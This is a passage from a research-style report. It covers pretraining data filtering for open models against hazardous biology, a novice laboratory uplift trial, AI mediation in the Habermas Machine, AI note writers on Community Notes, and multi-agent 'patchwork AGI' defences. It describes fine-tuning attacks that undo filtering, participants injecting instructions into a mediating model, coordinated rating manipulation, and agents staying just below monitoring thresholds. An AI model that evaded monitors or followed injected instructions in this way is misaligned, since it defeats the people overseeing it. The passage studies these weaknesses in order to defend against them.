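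Performance may also decline without any update, for instance when a hospital starts treating different patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that current quality rules require further testing after release when a manufacturer changes the design, so they may miss such drift. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that studies before sale test one version at one moment and can bankrupt small companies. But monitoring finds some errors only after they have reached patients, so accepting more uncertainty before sale is easier to justify for a product that drafts text for a doctor than for one that starts treatment by itself.

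### Errors between two cleared products

Device law gives every product a responsible manufacturer, but a hospital may connect products that no manufacturer has tested together. Suppose one program removes noise from low-dose lung scans, and another marks small growths called nodules. The first program's manufacturer has shown that radiologists find its images clear, and the second program's manufacturer has shown that its program finds 95% of nodules on ordinary scans. When the hospital connects the two programs, the first smooths away some of the faintest nodules, and the second finds only 85%.

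Both programs may work exactly as their makers tested them. If the second program's label excludes processed scans, the hospital has gone beyond the intended use, perhaps because a technician connected the programs without knowing about the limit. If the label does not mention processed scans, nobody has clearly broken a rule. The fault may also begin after an approved update. If the first company makes its smoothing stronger under its change control plan, it has no reason to notify the second company, whose product it does not know about.

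The radiologist is a weaker safeguard than usual because she sees the same smoothed image. The hospital will not detect the problem quickly from its figures either. If 20 patients a month have nodules, the average number of misses rises from one to three a month, but three or more misses would occur by chance in about 8% of months even without the fault. Doctors may also discover a miss only when the patient returns a year later.

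US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but someone first has to suspect the device. Even then, if two companies' products are involved, each company can test its own product alone and find nothing wrong. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper recognises a related difficulty within a single product, where limited information about a supplier's model makes it hard to trace an error to its source. When the error arises between two products, the evidence is also split between companies that may have no contract with each other.

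The hospital is therefore best placed to notice the fault, since only it has the original scans and the results from both programs. It could run the nodule program on a sample of scans before and after smoothing and have a radiologist examine every disagreement. This would expose the fault without waiting for patients to fall ill. To do this, the hospital must keep the original scans and record which version of each program it used.

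A large hospital can do this, but a small clinic may not have enough staff or cases. If one company sold the two programs as a single product, it would have to test them together. If a clinic buys them separately, the companies could at least publish the kinds of processed scan they have tested and tell customers about each update, so that clinics using the same combination could pool their results.

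## Open models trained without hazardous biological knowledge

A manufacturer can keep a medical product within its intended use at least partly because it controls the software, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. *Position* (2026) distinguishes three places to limit what an AI system can do: the training data, the model's weights, and the surrounding system, which includes CaMeL's interpreter. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the surrounding system. Developers usually train refusals into the weights late, after the model has learned dangerous material, and further training can remove them. Researchers have therefore tried to publish models that never learned the dangerous material, mostly in biology, where the same knowledge can help people make a vaccine or a weapon.

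### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for training data. First, a program searches every document for terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents pass this stage, which takes little computing because the program only looks up words. A small language model can then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

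The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter removed every document flagged by the word search, 8% to 9% of the total, and skipped the second stage. When the team used the second stage in the last part of training, it returned nearly half of the flagged documents, so a simple word search evidently discards a lot of harmless text.

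O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous subjects. The standard test has four options per question, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. The filtered models showed no apparent decline on standard tests of general knowledge and common sense.

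The filtered models showed substantial resistance to further training on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not give the filtered models this knowledge, although it quickly undid a leading safeguard that developers add after training.

Still, 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount and that someone able to start such training could easily continue it. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the relatively harmless research material they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

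### When the information comes from outside

Filtering gives little protection when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, because filtering had removed facts but left the ability to find them in a text.

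Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. Combined with filtering, it also worked well against several other attacks. However, none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a document can read it without a model. A model may still explain passages the reader would not have understood, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find.

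The same weakness makes filtered models more useful to honest users. A hospital could give a filtered model its current treatment guidelines and ask questions about them. A company that keeps its weights closed could connect its model to a restricted library for approved researchers only. Access would then depend on the library, which the company can close, rather than on whether the model refuses requests.

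Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

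### Filtering as models grow

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model. In 2026, several teams trained models of different sizes to see how the effect changes with size, though none of these models had more than 6.9 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from language models while trying to keep the rest of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English texts.

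The best version of token filtering left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of only about 30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

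A model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions. Some of these answers were fluent but entirely false, which could harm an ordinary user who trusted them. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the models to refuse medical questions. The models with the best token filtering refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary requests more often. However, filtered models were poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily teach them to treat the branches differently.

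These results do not show what would happen in the largest models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can arise from data that a filter correctly classified as harmless. Developers might not yet be filtering for specific dangers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future training.

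### Biology models without certain viruses

Some biology models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. NVIDIA, which helped develop it, lists versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The developers published the model openly, and its training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

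The exclusion worked as intended in ordinary use. BioNews reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when asked for viruses that infect humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that the model also became worse at predictions about human viruses. This is a drawback for defenders, because the same predictions could help researchers understand a new outbreak.

A model that fails to answer a request for hazardous biological knowledge may still contain that knowledge or be able to learn it quickly. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore uses Evo 2 to test whether a model acquires the excluded knowledge with further training, and whether its internal representations hold relevant information that its output does not reveal.

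*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) later examined the first condition in protein models. It compared models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins and their close relatives. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but not on others. The lost performance could be recovered, but this took more resources for larger models.

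In Rathi and Radford's experiments, by contrast, the training needed for recovery was a smaller share of the original training in larger models. Both findings may be true, because a smaller share of a much longer training run can still be more training. The absolute amount matters more to a publisher, because an attacker starts from the finished model and only has to do the additional training.

Openness can still help defenders build on such a model. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2 to look for biosecurity-relevant features in DNA from mixed samples. The probes' developers kept their code and data private because of possible misuse but offer access on request, so the tool is less open than Evo 2 itself.

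### FlexOlmo's separate experts

Filtering requires a developer to decide before training what to leave out, and the decision applies to every user. Building a model from removable parts could postpone that decision. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, developed for organisations that cannot share their data, such as a hospital that may want a model to learn from its records without handing them to anyone.

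FlexOlmo starts from a public model. Each data owner receives a copy, adds a new part called an expert, and trains that expert on its own data while the public part stays fixed. The owner then sends back the trained expert but not the data. A router combines the experts by sending each token to the most suitable ones. The experts can be combined without joint training because each has learned to work alongside the same public model. When Shi and colleagues did not train the experts to do this, the average score of a version with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

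The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Across 31 tasks it averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues measured the cost of keeping the data apart on the four-expert version, which also received some extra training for its router:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
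| Trained on all the data together, equal computing | 46.3 |
| Trained on all the data together, double the computing | 51.5 |

Separation therefore cost nothing at equal computing, but a developer with all the data and more computing could do better.

Removing an expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, since no other part was trained on it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but otherwise changed little. While an expert is present, some of its data may leak. In a test on 10,000 mathematics documents, they extracted 0.7% of them from FlexOlmo, and 0.1% from a public model that was not trained on them.

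The guarantee covers a specific set of data rather than a whole subject, so if a laboratory withdraws its virology expert, the model still has whatever virology the public part learned from the web. A hospital can identify its own records, but nobody has a complete list of the texts from which a model could learn hazardous biology.

### Confining a subject to a removable part

Another group of methods trains a model on mixed data but tries to confine what it learns about a subject to one part of the model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this with virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. During training, the method let only certain parts of the model learn from virology terms, and the researchers later deleted those parts. This made the model much worse at predicting text on sensitive biology and only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports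 that a refined version works better than filtering when some documents are mislabeled, but requires more computing.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to a shared core, one for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. Training on ordinary text always updates the core, and occasionally includes a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. Switching off the virology module then removes most of what the model learned only from virology papers.

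The main test of GRAM used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so a vaccine laboratory could have virology on and cybersecurity off. This applies the security principle of least privilege, under which users get only the access they need, to a model's knowledge. GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

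With half of the labels missing, GRAM left less knowledge of a removed subject than filtering did. Roland and colleagues measure the remaining knowledge as the share of the full model's training that would give the same performance. This share was 85% for filtering, because unlabelled papers went into the training data as ordinary text. It was 60% for GRAM, probably because a module that has started to specialise also absorbs much of the unlabelled material on its subject.

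The retained 60% includes general command of language, which the core is supposed to have and which makes up much of the skill a small model needs to predict a virology paper. The retained share shrank as models grew. The measure covers only text prediction, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether the models could help with laboratory work.

The researchers tested resistance to further training only mildly, using about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Some knowledge may be impossible to separate, because vaccine researchers and attackers need much of the same biology. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it has not used GRAM in any of its products and may never do so.

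The developer of an open model would have to delete the sensitive modules before publication, because anyone who has the weights can switch a disabled module back on. Everyone who downloads the model then gets the same reduced version, as with filtering. Choosing modules for each user works only while the developer or another trusted organisation keeps the complete model.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

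The harm if these limits fail depends partly on how much a model helps someone without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the work of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

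The trial's main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial showed some signs of a smaller benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, although this difference could be due to chance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An analysis planned after the trial estimated that using models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

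Nine successes are too few to rule out a considerable effect. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make such work easy for novices. It is weaker evidence about newer models or about experts, who would not struggle with the basic skills.

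Developers had already become more cautious before the results appeared. O'Brien and colleagues cite three assessments from 2025. Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training who sought weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google warned that a revised Gemini might reach its critical level within months. These assessments do not contradict the trial, which could not rule out the risk either.

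A publisher of open weights has to choose the training data before anyone can test the finished model, and cannot reliably strengthen the model's protections after release. Filtering text takes little computing, so even weak evidence of danger may justify removing the most hazardous material. Leaving out whole areas of virology requires stronger evidence, because researchers working on vaccines and outbreaks would lose a useful tool.

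## AI in public deliberation: the Habermas Machine and Community Notes

In public decisions, designers can limit what a model may decide, rather than filtering its training data to limit what it knows. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, lets AI systems write corrections to misleading posts. In both cases AI proposes text and people choose, as in Drexler's open agency. Buterin counts Community Notes among his d/acc defences of public information, so it also has to withstand manipulation.

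### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each person privately. In a typical session, five people discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

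1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion that the others do not see.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. An ordinary vote-counting rule, the Schulze method, combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner. Near-identical candidates cannot split the vote under this rule. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
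5. The five people rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, the people rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the statements' popularity. It also gives each predicted ranking equal weight, so nobody gains influence by claiming to feel more strongly.

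### Preferences and agreement

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The machine has a larger advantage in speed, since it needs seconds and a person needs several minutes.

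The comparison with mediators left out the critiques. In three other samples, people preferred the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. A further experiment showed that the critiques themselves helped, because people ranked revisions lower when the machine generated them without the critiques.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group that supported and opposed a proposal. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as if one group in five had moved from 3–2 to 4–1. It did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. However, views also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI.

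On average, 29% of a group's members held the minority opinion. That opinion had an estimated weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, based on the texts' wording, so the statements did not simply follow the majority. However, people's own positions moved more often towards the majority than away from it.

In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the Habermas Machine in three weekly online sessions. They discussed nine questions, and their views moved somewhat in a consistent direction on five. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

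The same team ran all these experiments in Britain in 2023. The assembly replicated the earlier results in a more representative sample, but its conclusions were not binding. An independent trial on a real decision, such as how a town spends part of its budget, would be much stronger evidence.

### Objections to engineered consensus

People may endorse a statement because it is vague, or because they share a mistake. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants. If five residents wrongly believe their hospital has money for only one more year, the machine can write a clear and popular statement based on that error. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts first, but the 2023 sessions left out that phase.

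Some critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus. The same review reports Palomo Hernández's argument in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the choice of training data, target and counting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections, noting that a group can endorse a statement that fairly records its disagreement. Still, selecting statements for endorsement does not ensure that disagreements people would rather not read about are preserved.

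Using AI may also change who takes part in deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join if AI would facilitate the discussion, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the assembly no longer represents the public, even if the AI facilitates fairly.

The experiments used groups of up to five people, but the main attraction of AI mediation is that it might work for thousands. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a statement for a very large group may be bland, and that it is hard to check whether it reflects 1,000 opinions or includes invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then merging the results ten at a time in two further rounds. Residents could check their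 own table's statement. But if each of the three rounds had an 80% chance of keeping a point that only a minority cares about, about 51% of such points (0.8³) would reach the final statement.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that more machine capacity does not give people more time to read and respond, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would save time, but people would also do less of the reading and criticising that lets them correct the machine.

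### Scoring agreement across camps

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If the average rating decided which notes to show, the larger political camp would control the result. The scoring program instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give its core formula:

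predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating across the platform, iᵤ is the rater's generosity and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, using no information about anyone's politics, and raters who often disagree end up far apart on the scale. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the program publishes a note only if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

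Suppose μ is 0.2 and 100 equally generous people (iᵤ = 0) rate two notes. Ninety of them have a viewpoint of −0.5, and ten have a viewpoint of 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 90 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average rating from the 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness (iₙ) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Viewpoint (fₙ) | 0 | −0.9 |
| Published? | yes | no |

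Note B has the higher average, but the formula attributes much of its support to the raters' viewpoint. The predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.35 + (−0.5 × −0.9) = 1.0 for someone in the larger camp and 0.1 for someone in the smaller camp. The real program estimates all the values at once, pulls them towards zero and applies further checks. In practice a note needs at least about ten ratings.

The standard for publishing a note is hard to meet. Truong and colleagues report that X published only 8.3% of the notes that volunteers proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who will see a post have already seen it.

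### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. X announced such a scheme on 1 July 2025 (quoted in The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025) and accepted the first AI writer on 2 September.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how X admits AI writers to Community Notes. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok models. X checks each writer's 50 latest trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must label at least 98% as free of abuse. Another model predicts whether raters would find the notes relevant and free of opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

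After admission, a writer's daily quota of notes depends on people's ratings. X calculates a score by subtracting the number of notes rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful and dividing the result by the total. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. This discourages writers from flooding volunteers with poor drafts, but it also gives them a strong incentive to please raters.

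**Volume.** Published notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own AI, the Community Writer, produced 52% of published notes. If its share was the same in September, everyone else, including other AI writers, published about 11% fewer notes than people alone had a year earlier (0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89). AI may therefore have replaced some human work as well as adding to it, but the decline could have other causes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports research that found that note writing and rating fell after X introduced its Grok chatbot, which users can also ask to check a post. The research did not prove that Grok caused these declines.

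When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. A different AI writer, studied in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), was slower than people. Its successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to earn a helpful rating, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes. Speed therefore depends on the writer's design and on how early it gets access to posts.

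**Accuracy.** The slower writer earned a helpful rating for 13% of its notes, compared with 18% for people, but raters judged only 1% of its notes unhelpful, compared with 4%. According to the study, AI notes collected fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. These figures measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review found numerous AI drafts that were wrong or lacked context, including one that claimed Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021 when he was serving his second term. In the examples it gives, human raters kept the notes from appearing. That is encouraging, but raters are less likely to catch a plausible mistake about a clinical trial than an obvious error about who is president.

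### What outsiders can check

X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, all notes and ratings, so anyone can recalculate which notes should have appeared. SpaceXAI has also published the Community Writer's code and the instructions it gives the models. Outsiders can see how the system selects posts and drafts, but they would need the same customised Grok models to reproduce a particular note.

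Tessler and colleagues published their questions and the participants' responses, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) has already reused them for a different purpose. The data let outsiders check the experiments' statistics, but a participant in a real assembly would want to know whether the machine predicted her own preferences correctly. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that participants could see these predictions and correct them. This would show the machine's errors to the people best able to recognise them.

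### Coordinated manipulation

A group that wants to publish a misleading note has to make it look popular with both camps. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, found that coordinated accounts could imitate this agreement. Using historical data, they calculated that fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They studied only the core formula, without X's other protections, and say X has since added defences against this attack. Public code and data made the study possible, and they can also help an attacker plan.

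Blocking a good note may be easier, because a rule that requires support from both camps gives each camp something close to a veto. In the example above, suppose five of the ten people in the smaller camp rate note A at zero. That camp's average falls to 0.4 and the note's helpfulness to exactly 0.4, which is too low for publication. Five people out of 100 have then blocked a note that everyone else liked.

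Truong and colleagues tested this danger by running X's published code on simulated raters. In the simulations, 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted. When about 12% consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the program published no helpful notes because it could no longer identify the bad raters. Real raters may behave differently, and X could detect some of these accounts by other means. Even so, the results suggest that the system is better at protecting readers from one-sided notes than at stopping organised raters from suppressing good ones.

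An attacker could also use language models to run the rating accounts, so reserving the decision for people only works if X can tell which accounts belong to people.

The Habermas Machine reads participants' text directly, which creates a different weakness. As *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explains, a participant can write instructions to the model instead of an opinion. In a group of five, the others would probably notice a strange statement and rank it low or criticise it. Participants are less likely to notice a small change in a statement that combines 1,000 opinions. A participant could also exaggerate a disagreement in the critique, hoping to benefit from the extra weight that revised statements gave to minorities. Ranking limits what people can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but it does not stop them from misstating their views.

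### Influence through drafting

People who can only accept or reject drafts can block bad text, but their choice is limited to what has been written. The Community Writer shows how much selection can happen before anyone votes. In four weeks of June 2026, it received 682,889 posts from the largest feed. One model discarded all but 116,649 as unlikely to receive a helpful note. The system drafted notes for 76,787 posts, and further models rejected most of the drafts. It submitted notes on 8,981 posts, 1.3% of the original number, and raters approved notes on 946.

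Most posts need no correction, so this is not evidence of bias. But raters would find it hard to notice a consistent gap in the selection, because they never see the missing notes. Grok models write the drafts, and a customised Grok predicts which ones raters will like, so drafting and filtering may have the same gaps. The system also withdraws some notes after only three ratings if another model predicts they will fail.

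Two features limit this influence. The Community Writer learns from past ratings, so it has to adapt to the volunteers' taste, and anyone can write a competing note. Yet 42% of the posts with a published note in June had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note. Some volunteers may instead have stopped looking for posts to correct because an AI had usually written a note already. If that continues, fewer people will be in the habit of writing competing notes, even though they will still be allowed to.

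Authorship of Community Notes can be concentrated among several AI writers, not only in one company's. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* attributed 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026 to eight AI contributors. X's Keith Coleman replied that people clearly value these notes. People can value the notes even when authorship is this concentrated, because raters judge one note at a time and don't vote on which subjects or languages receive attention.

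In the Habermas Machine, participants saw four statements per round, each selected from 16 drafts written by the same model. The design prevented exact repetition but did not otherwise ensure that the drafts covered a range of views. If the model that predicted participants' rankings was less accurate for some people, perhaps because they wrote in non-standard English, it could eliminate their favourite draft before they saw it.

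Tessler and colleagues looked for political influence. In the 2023 assembly, groups that saw more statements on one side of an issue did not move significantly towards that side. This is reassuring about crude bias, but the test was small and measured only whether statements leaned for or against a proposal. A statement about hospital waiting times could be balanced on whether to raise taxes and still omit the option of training more nurses.

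A better test would be to give the same opinions to models from different developers, assign their drafts to groups at random, and compare what the groups decide. If the decisions differed consistently by model, the drafting model would be influencing them despite having no vote. Community Notes could run a similar test by varying which AI writers get the first chance at a post. Miller and colleagues also plan a forum for comparing writers directly. Until such tests show little effect, organisers could reserve some places on every ballot for drafts by people or by an unrelated model.

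## Agents from several organisations: collective behaviour and responsibility

Community Notes has one operator, which can change the rules or expel an AI writer that misbehaves. When different organisations run their own agents, there may be no such operator. The agents can hire one another, exchange data and compete for the same customers. Their interactions can cause a failure that none of their owners can see or stop, and if it hurts someone, it may be hard to say which owner is responsible.

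### Patchwork AGI

Drexler thought that many bounded services could together do anything useful that a general agent could. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider how something similar might happen without anyone planning it. They call the result patchwork AGI, meaning general capability that arises from a network of agents, none of which is general alone.

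In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the agents in the example could have produced the report alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. The most capable models cost more than most tasks justify, so businesses will often prefer a cheaper specialist that is good enough. Shared protocols already let agents find and use outside tools. General capability could build up slowly as more agents join, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could buy missing skills from each other. They could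 also hire people for narrow jobs, such as visiting a warehouse, while the agents still set the goals.

Producing a financial report is far from general capability, and a single agent with search and coding tools can now do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could complete only software tasks that took a skilled person less than three hours. METR, which measures this, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). If a single agent becomes general before any network does, the hypothesis is wrong about which comes first. The safeguards could still be useful, because general agents from different companies would also interact.

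A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because safety testers usually examine one system at a time, and agents A to D would each fail a test that required the whole report. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but their members cannot do alone, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. Both methods require someone who can observe the whole network.

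### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence, on the principle that no single measure is likely to be enough.

| Layer | Examples | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Registered identities, fees for harmful behaviour, automatic halts | An operator that controls entry to the network |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, confinement | Each developer, with someone to check the agent before entry |
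| Monitoring | Detection of unusual activity, human overseers, investigation of failures | An organisation that can observe activity across the network |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Governments, insurers and licensed auditors |

Suppose agent C misreads a filing. Accountants often put losses in brackets, and C drops the brackets, so a loss of $40 million becomes a profit of $40 million. Agent D therefore finds a strong recovery, and agent A recommends the shares.

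In the proposed market, a tamper-evident record would show that C changed the figure, and C's registered identity would link it to its legal owner. C's role would let it read filings but not trade shares, which extends least privilege from the parts of one assistant to whole agents. For important work, C might have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. An automatic contract could also withhold payment until an AI judge accepted the work, but this would help only if the judge noticed the missing brackets.

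Market rules can also make harmful behaviour expensive. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information. They admit that some redundancy is useful. A second agent that independently extracts the $40 million loss adds almost no new text, but its figure would expose C's mistake.

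Safety can be a commercial disadvantage. An agent that checks its work costs more and takes longer, so customers who cannot tell that it is safer may choose a less careful one. Safety certificates could let providers charge more for safer agents, as long as customers trust whoever issues the certificates.

The market would also be separate from the open internet, with controls on everything that enters or leaves. But the agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and any channel they use to do so can also spread harm. Human approval helps when only a few important actions need it. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check 30 an hour, so a market with 6,000 such actions an hour would need 200 reviewers at a time.

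Monitoring has a similar weakness if agents know the rules. An agent that knows how many transactions will trigger a halt can stay just below that number. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some thresholds to be secret and changeable. Such thresholds are harder to evade, but they also make it harder for a company to show that the operator has halted its agents unfairly.

Making each agent safe is the only measure that could work without an authority over the whole network, and even then someone has to keep unsafe agents out. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs some central enforcement, but warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central system and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Buterin's programme of decentralised defence is meant to avoid this dependence on central control.

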